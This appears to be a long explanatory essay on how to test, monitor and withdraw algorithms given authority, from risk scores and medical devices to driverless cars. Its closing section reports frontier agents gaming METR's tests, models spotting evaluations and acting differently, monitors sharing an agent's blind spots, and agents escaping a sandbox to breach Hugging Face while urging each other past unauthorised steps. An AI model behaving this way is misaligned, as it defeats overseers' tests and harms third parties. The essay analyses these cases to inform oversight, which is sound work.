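Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.39. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread, so it lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales.)

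Two tasks from one of the underlying studies show how this can happen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The AI was equally accurate on the bird and hotel-review tasks, and the screens looked the same. People who were good at recognising birds probably also knew when to trust themselves over the AI. With the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI even though it was better at the task than they were.

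Across the experiments, adding AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. Combining the two led to a loss of 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. The losses matter for courts and hospitals, which mostly want help with decisions and often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff.

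Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that the division of work was the cause.

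AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the figures may therefore be wrong, but the overall pattern reassuringly matches the one the researchers found by hand in the earlier analysis. Both analyses measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would catch a rare disaster.

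### When the suggestion is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists notice bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong on purpose. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

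| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how many of those mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Radiologists don't always defer to the software. In the MASAI trial, they recalled fewer than half of the women whom it rated most at risk.

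Long use of a tool may also weaken the skill needed to supervise it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, when doctors used AI on some days but not others, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients examined without it.

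The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also did more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study is a good reason to check whether doctors lose skill, but one before-and-after comparison can't establish that they do.

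### Did a doctor really decide?

In the experiments, a person looked at each case. A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility, is partly about whether anyone seriously did so. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage. The company told Becker's that the tool is only a guide, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

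No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, because the insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. The case could therefore establish whether doctors made the decisions but leave the tool's accuracy unknown.

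The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, which is about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. If the report is accurate, staff had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm, whatever their formal authority.

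The plaintiffs' best-known figure is weaker. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports their allegation that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate. Their complaint bases that rate on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer much about the other 9,980 denials.

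The March order also cites a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool. That is suspicious, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or how many the tool caused. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case is due to be ready for trial in December 2027, and the September *Scheduling Order* (2026) has already extended one earlier deadline.

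### Drivers with little to do

A driver who supervises a car may have a second or two to notice an error. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a video on her phone.

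The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which is to be expected when someone watches a machine drive correctly for hours. Uber had earlier cut its crews from two people to one. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

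Ordinary drivers have a similar job when they use partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires them to keep watching the road. IIHS reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that these systems prevent crashes. It rated the safeguards of 14 systems, such as checks on whether the driver is watching, and gave 11 its lowest mark. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Partial automation gives drivers little to do but relies on them to step in when needed. Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, perhaps because it steps in when a person who is already driving makes a mistake.

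In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and in February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict, which included $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026).

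Tesla has appealed. In November 2026 it was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If the verdict stands, manufacturers will have a strong financial reason to find out how drivers behave with their systems. But the case concerns only one driver, so it is poor evidence of how often supervision fails.

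### What the law means by meaningful review

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. European regulators say that a token human review doesn't exempt a decision from the rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

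In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice gave more weight to what happened in practice than to who formally made the decision. It treated the credit score itself as the decision because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A company therefore can't safely avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee make the final decision if that decision nearly always follows the score.

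However, frequent agreement between a reviewer and a tool is hard to interpret. If the tool is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 98 per cent of cases, and one who approves everything without looking will agree in 100 per cent. Green notes that some official guidance treats too much agreement as a sign that the process is really automated. Reviewers who know this may overturn good outputs to look independent.

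Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, is more specific about what supervisors need. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations using them must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but suppliers and organisations could meet them all with supervisors who still miss most errors, because the Act sets no minimum detection rate.

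### Testing the supervisor

An organisation can measure how often supervisors catch an algorithm's errors by planting errors among real cases. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add an image of a weapon to a bag's scan. A hospital could attach wrong suggestions to some stored scans, and a court could do the same with closed cases. The organisation should count both the share of planted errors that supervisors catch and the share of correct outputs they wrongly overturn, since a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error.

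A test of human reviewers should give them a realistic workload. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim in a system for rejecting claims in bulk, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system. Testers could vary the time reviewers have for each case and find the point below which they catch far fewer errors.

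They could also vary what reviewers see. In Utah, some of the doctors who check prescription renewals could get the patient's full record, while the others see only what the AI gathered. Comparing the two groups would show how many more errors doctors catch with the full record. An employer's records can help test whether reviewers have the power to refuse, because they should show how often refusals stand and whether reviewers who refuse often get worse evaluations.

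With these results, a supervisor could reduce the proof an algorithm needs by a known amount. Suppose a tool makes no serious errors in 250 cases. By the rule of three, its error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. If its supervisors also catch 30 out of 30 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 10 per cent. Together, these bounds suggest that serious errors would get through in at most about 0.12 per cent of cases. Showing the same for the tool alone would take about 2,500 cases without a serious error. This reduction holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the tool's own and the supervisors don't know which cases are tests.

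## What evidence is needed after authority has been granted?

Planted errors show how well a tool and its supervisors work at the time of the test, but either can get worse afterwards. The people the tool assesses may change. For example, a risk score built on one decade's records may overestimate reoffending in the next if crime falls. A software update that fixes one problem can also create another.

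The algorithm's own decisions can alter the data as well. Suppose a hospital model correctly flags certain pneumonia patients as high-risk, doctors treat them early and most recover. A model retrained on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Selective labels, which make court scores hard to check, are another example.

Monitors usually look for drift by watching for a rise in errors, but this can miss a flaw that was there from the start. For example, a tool that has been wrong in a fifth of cases since its first day would show no rise in errors.

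### Seven years of swapped formulas

In 2018, the Dutch probation service introduced OxRec, a tool developed at the University of Oxford that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years. Probation officers consider its result when they advise prosecutors and judges, and they used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the tool had not made correct predictions since its introduction.

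The service's software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which made prisoners' risk look too low and other people's too high. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Officers had no way to enter a serious mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as not having one.

The inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of inputs, with and without the flaws. For general reoffending, about 21 per cent of results fell into the wrong risk category, 14 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6 per cent. If real cases resembled the simulated ones, officers would have seen the wrong category for general reoffending about 9,200 times a year. But some combinations of inputs are far more common than others, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

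OxRec's developers had tested it on Dutch offenders before the launch. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, where they had built it. That study measured how well the formula predicted reoffending, but could not show whether the probation service's software applied it correctly. Somebody could have found the swap in an afternoon by inventing a few prisoners and calculating their scores by hand from the published formula. American reviewers found PATTERN's coding errors because Congress had required regular checks, whereas the Dutch service had no routine for revalidating OxRec.

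Officers were also unlikely to notice. A training podcast told them their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss, and their final assessments matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases.

OxRec may have drifted too. Its weights are based on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the service never retrained the tool on the data collected since 2018. Correcting the code would not show whether those weights still suit Dutch suspects.

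### How many cases must someone check?

To detect drift, somebody has to check a sample of cases and compare the errors with an agreed rate. Suppose a hospital has accepted an error rate of 1 per cent and wants to know whether it has risen to 2 per cent. It will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise. The number of cases it needs is approximately

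*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the accepted rate and *p*₁ the higher one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, *n* is about 790.

In 800 cases, the hospital would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it investigates whenever reviewers find 13 or more, it will have a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time and catch a doubled error rate about 81 per cent of the time. (Errors come in whole numbers, so the hospital can't hit its targets exactly.)

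The number of cases needed to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare error is roughly 8 divided by the old rate. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 errors in 10,000 would therefore require checking about 80,000 cases. Hardly anyone will pay doctors to check that many prescriptions, so protection against rare disasters has to come mostly from limits on what the software may do, such as the cap on Control-IQ's automatic insulin doses.

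Even 800 checks can take a long time. If Doctronic's AI issued 1,000 renewals a month in the third phase of Utah's pilot and doctors checked the minimum of 5 per cent, they would need 16 months to check 800. By then, an error rate that had doubled from 1 to 2 per cent would have produced 320 wrong renewals instead of 160. The FDA should do this kind of calculation before it accepts monitoring in place of earlier proof.

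Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that ran a separate test every month at the 5 per cent significance level would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool had not changed.

### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Reviewers also have to choose the right cases to check. If they look only at complaints, or at patients the tool flagged, they can miss a serious decline in the tool's performance.

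In the eye clinic from the section on medical decisions, software makes 87 correct referrals and 84 unnecessary ones for every 1,000 patients, and misses 13 people with disease. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, and the software now makes 60 correct referrals and 58 unnecessary ones, and misses 40 people with disease. Specialists still find disease in 51 per cent of the patients referred to them, so the software seems as reliable as before, and the clinic could easily attribute the fall in referrals to a healthier group of patients.

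The clinic can find out how many cases the software misses by examining a random sample of the patients it cleared. In a sample of 300, the clinic would expect about 5 missed cases with the old camera and 14 with the new one. Most of the 300 will have healthy eyes, but no cheaper record contains the missed cases.

### Approving changes in advance

Under the FDA's usual rules, a device's maker needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the agency approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

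In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks to patients. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to add support for a second camera if sensitivity on 500 new patients stays above 85 per cent.

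These plans are a good idea because they can set the pass mark before anybody has seen the results, which Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't do. But they cover only the changes a maker chooses to make. If a hospital's patient population gets older or the hospital starts saving its images in a different format, performance can fall even though nobody has changed the software.

In August 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 authorised AI medical devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reasons were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early are more likely to have been there from the start than to result from drift, so better tests before sale might have caught many of them.

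The researchers also found that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. One would expect this if validation catches faults, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their devices and so have more chances to discover a fault.

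### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing.

According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software update caused this. Waymo had already programmed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking the school bus and moved on. The update was meant to improve one skill but damaged another, so developers need to repeat old tests after each update as well as test whatever they changed.

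Waymo's own monitoring recorded a case on 22 September, but outsiders seem to have exposed how common the problem was. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a bus near children who were getting off. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the same incident led Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras, which had recorded passings whether or not anybody complained. The district found 20 illegal passings since August.

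Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The district disagreed, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

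At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the original fault could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the assistant's answer was wrong.

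In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The timing alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix covers about nine months of school. If cars passed 10 buses a month before the fix and 3 a month afterwards, there would be 20 incidents before and 27 after, even though the fix had cut the monthly rate by 70 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

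### Why a good crash rate didn't reveal the fault

When NHTSA began investigating the school-bus fault, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo knew of no collision caused by the fault, so the problem did not show up in the crash figures. When The Independent asked about the buses, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks.

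Even if that is true, it is almost no evidence about school buses. If one illegal passing in 1,000 hit a child, 24 passings would have only about a 2 per cent chance of causing a collision. To support its claim to be better than human drivers, Waymo needs to show what share of stopped school buses its cars pass illegally, and the same figure for humans. The human figure may well be high, since five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

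### Who can take the authority back?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a driverless permit immediately if it thinks the cars are unsafe, and it suspended Cruise's 22 days after the dragging. It can also withdraw part of a permission. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from state freeways, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones, and another had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic. Within days Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

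Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop, because Texas law prevents local bodies from regulating self-driving cars. NHTSA can order a recall anywhere in the country if it finds a safety defect, but it must first investigate and hear the company's side, and companies usually act before it issues an order. A recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo had updated all the affected cars more than three weeks before it filed its school-bus recall, and they had kept driving.

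The FDA can order a recall when a device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The agency has more difficulty withdrawing a clearance that it should not have given. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that it had used the wrong procedure to withdraw its clearance of a knee implant.

Withdrawal was slower in the Dutch case. The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but paused OxRec only on 12 February 2026. The inspectorate thought a temporary pause made sense if the service couldn't repair the tool quickly, but didn't firmly recommend one because the service said a pause would badly disrupt its work. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nobody can now reconstruct whether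 officers would have given different advice. The service intended to resume using OxRec after improving it. Louisiana's parole statute has no trigger for withdrawing TIGER, so the tool would keep its power over hearings even if its accuracy fell.

Companies can usually stop their own products fastest, but they lose money when they do. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo suspended its service in six cities in May 2026 because its cars might drive into floodwater. After a first incident in San Antonio in April, Waymo had thought it could fix the software without interrupting the service. It changed its mind when videos showed two more cars in floodwater in Atlanta.

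### Permission that runs out

Once people rely on a product, regulators and customers are reluctant to give it up. Epic's first sepsis model stayed in use for years after the poor results from Michigan. The law can also favour older products. The inspectorate expects most of the EU AI Act's requirements to apply to OxRec only from August 2030, because the tool was already in use, whereas a new tool of the same kind would have to comply from December 2027. This delays protection for the people who may need it most, because older tools often have the most outdated data.

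Regulators could grant authority for a limited time, on conditions fixed in advance. For example, a tool could be allowed to decide alone for a year, provided that independent reviewers check 800 randomly chosen cases and find no more than 12 errors. If they find more, or nobody does the checks, the permission lapses. The operator then has to show that the tool still works well enough, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

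Companies may be less willing to invest in a product that could lose its permission at any annual review, although a published limit is easier to plan for than a sudden suspension after an accident. A bigger problem is that, with the limit above, a tool whose error rate had stayed at 1 per cent would still fail about one review in 16 by chance. A failed review should therefore lead first to closer supervision and a second sample, unless the errors are serious enough to justify suspending the tool at once.

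A time limit also works only if people can manage without the tool when the permission ends. Dutch probation officers could manage without OxRec because they already assessed each person with a structured questionnaire before they saw its result. During the pause, the service also planned safeguards such as having a colleague review the assessment. A clinic that had stopped training staff to read eye photographs would find it much harder to go back, and its regulator would be under pressure to renew the permission whatever the reviewers found.

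## Can the same standards be applied to advanced AI?

A regulator could let an eye test's permission lapse after more than 12 errors in 800 cases, because everyone would know what the test was for and what counted as an error. Such a rule is much harder to write for the most advanced AI systems, which companies call frontier AI. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain a contract or, as in Utah, decide whether to renew a prescription. An agent is a model that also acts, for example by running programs and searching the internet. It may plan and work towards a goal for hours without anyone approving each step.

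People worry that someone may misuse advanced AI to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. They also worry that an agent may act outside its authorised scope, for example by entering a system nobody asked it to touch. The most serious worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Agents have already acted outside their scope, but no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so nobody can estimate its rate from past cases.

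### Five conditions for proof

The evidence about scores, devices and cars is easiest to trust when five conditions hold. The system has a defined task, so testers know which cases to try. They can count its errors. They can compare it with a person doing the same job. Its failures are largely independent, so each trial adds new information. It behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.

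| | Recidivism score | Eye-disease device | Driverless car | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Yes, though arrests stand in for crimes | Yes | Yes, within its operational design domain | No, because users choose the task |
| Countable errors | Only among people released | Yes, if someone re-examines cleared patients | Crashes yes, dangerous driving less so | Some, but others stay hidden or depend on judgement |
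| Human comparator | Judges, whom courts rarely test | Eye specialists | Drivers, with disputed crash rates | For some tasks |
| Independent failures | No, one bad weight affects everyone | Not if the camera changes | Not after a faulty update | No, copies share a design and may communicate |
| Same behaviour when tested | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless its maker cheats | Not reliably |

None of the narrow systems fully meets every condition. Even software far simpler than an AI agent can behave differently in a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed millions of diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and control their pollution properly only during those tests. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads, where the software couldn't rely on the same clues. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, but a frontier model can learn to tell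 tests from real use without anyone intending it.

A frontier agent also does badly on all five conditions, which makes it harder for one kind of evidence to make up for the lack of another. Researchers studying bail could compensate for many of the missing outcomes by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, because the task and the errors were clear. Testers can compare an agent that writes programs with a programmer, but they have no human workforce to compare with thousands of identical agents that exchange messages in seconds.

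### One catastrophe in a million tasks

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an agent causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million tasks. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million independent trials without a catastrophe. The trials might run quickly, but somebody would have to check that each one had ended without harm. At ten minutes per task, checking them would take one person nearly 280 years of full-time work. The limit might still be too lenient, because a service that handled 10 million tasks a day would cause about ten catastrophes a day at that rate.

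The trials are also far from independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, so if one copy handles a situation badly, the others probably will too. Suppose testers run 3,000 different tasks 1,000 times each and see no failures. If all 3 million runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1 million. But if every copy handles a given task in the same way, there are only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. A model's responses vary from run to run, so the real bound is somewhere between these figures, but testers can't tell where unless they know how closely the failures are linked.

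Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards, but multiplying the safeguards' failure rates can understate the risk from an advanced AI agent. Suppose an agent attempts nothing harmful in 3,000 varied tasks, and a separate monitor catches all of 3,000 planted attempts. Each result gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate. Multiplying the two bounds, as for a tool and its human supervisors, gives one in a million after only 6,000 trials. However, the planted attempts may be easier to catch than the agent's own. A monitor built on the same model may also share the agent's blind spots, and a capable agent might act only when it expected the monitor to miss it.

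### When the result depends on how testers score cheating

Even an agent's abilities are becoming hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model can complete in 50% of attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

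When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test or broke a task's rules. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate depended greatly on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
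| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for estimating how much honest work a customer can expect. But anyone who wants to know what the model could achieve by any means should worry about the higher figures, because finding an unintended way around a problem is itself an ability.

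METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the general trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark results, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark results.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it means that a clean record isn't clear evidence in a model's favour the way it would be for a defibrillator. METR says that a conventional test before release can't resolve this uncertainty, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal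 systems.

### Models that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, worked with OpenAI to train models not to break rules covertly. The training made covert rule-breaking much rarer, but the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have been a response to being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites the two organisations' finding that models may behave differently when they are aware of a test.

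Newer models seem to be better at noticing when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later.

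These results show that models can recognise a test when asked, but not that they always check for one or act on it. Some of the clues they use also have little to do with testing. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other companies' models. But when other researchers altered the patterns inside models that are linked to recognising a test, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed, so awareness does seem to matter at least some of the time.

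An agent that recognises tests could make their results misleading, even if this changes its behaviour only slightly. Suppose an agent would do something harmful in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and does no harm in those. Testers would see harm in 0.2 per cent of trials and have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in 300. If they saw none, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 1 per cent, half the true rate. More tests of the same kind would increase the testers' confidence without correcting the error.

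Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may act recklessly because it has detected that the files are fake and nobody can be hurt. Evidence from real use avoids both errors, as road tests did for diesel cars, but people can gather it only after giving the agent some authority.

### What OpenAI's tests had missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. Many already had the correct answer but mistakenly believed the scoring required more.

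OpenAI had tested the isolation, but only against known weaknesses. It had also run these tests without the monitors it used for much of its other work. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

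The test encouraged persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An ordinary score would record each unsolved task as a failure without showing what the agent did after it got stuck, just as Cruise's crash figures did not show what its cars did after a crash.

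Testing agents one at a time would also have missed much of the danger. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. One hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to, though others refused to take part. These agents could lead one another into new mistakes, in addition to the shared mistakes that statisticians worry about in copies of a model.

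Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

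OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer. This is reassuring for customers, but the harm happened before the main model had any. Testers can't run an agent silently, as the Toronto hospital did with its model, because they have to let it act to learn what it does, so the test environment needs its own safety case.

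The same summer, OpenAI found failures in a second setting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model designed for long tasks, then paused their access because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. Staff built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. Gradual release worked well here because the model had few users at first and the company was watching them.

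### Capability thresholds and risk reports

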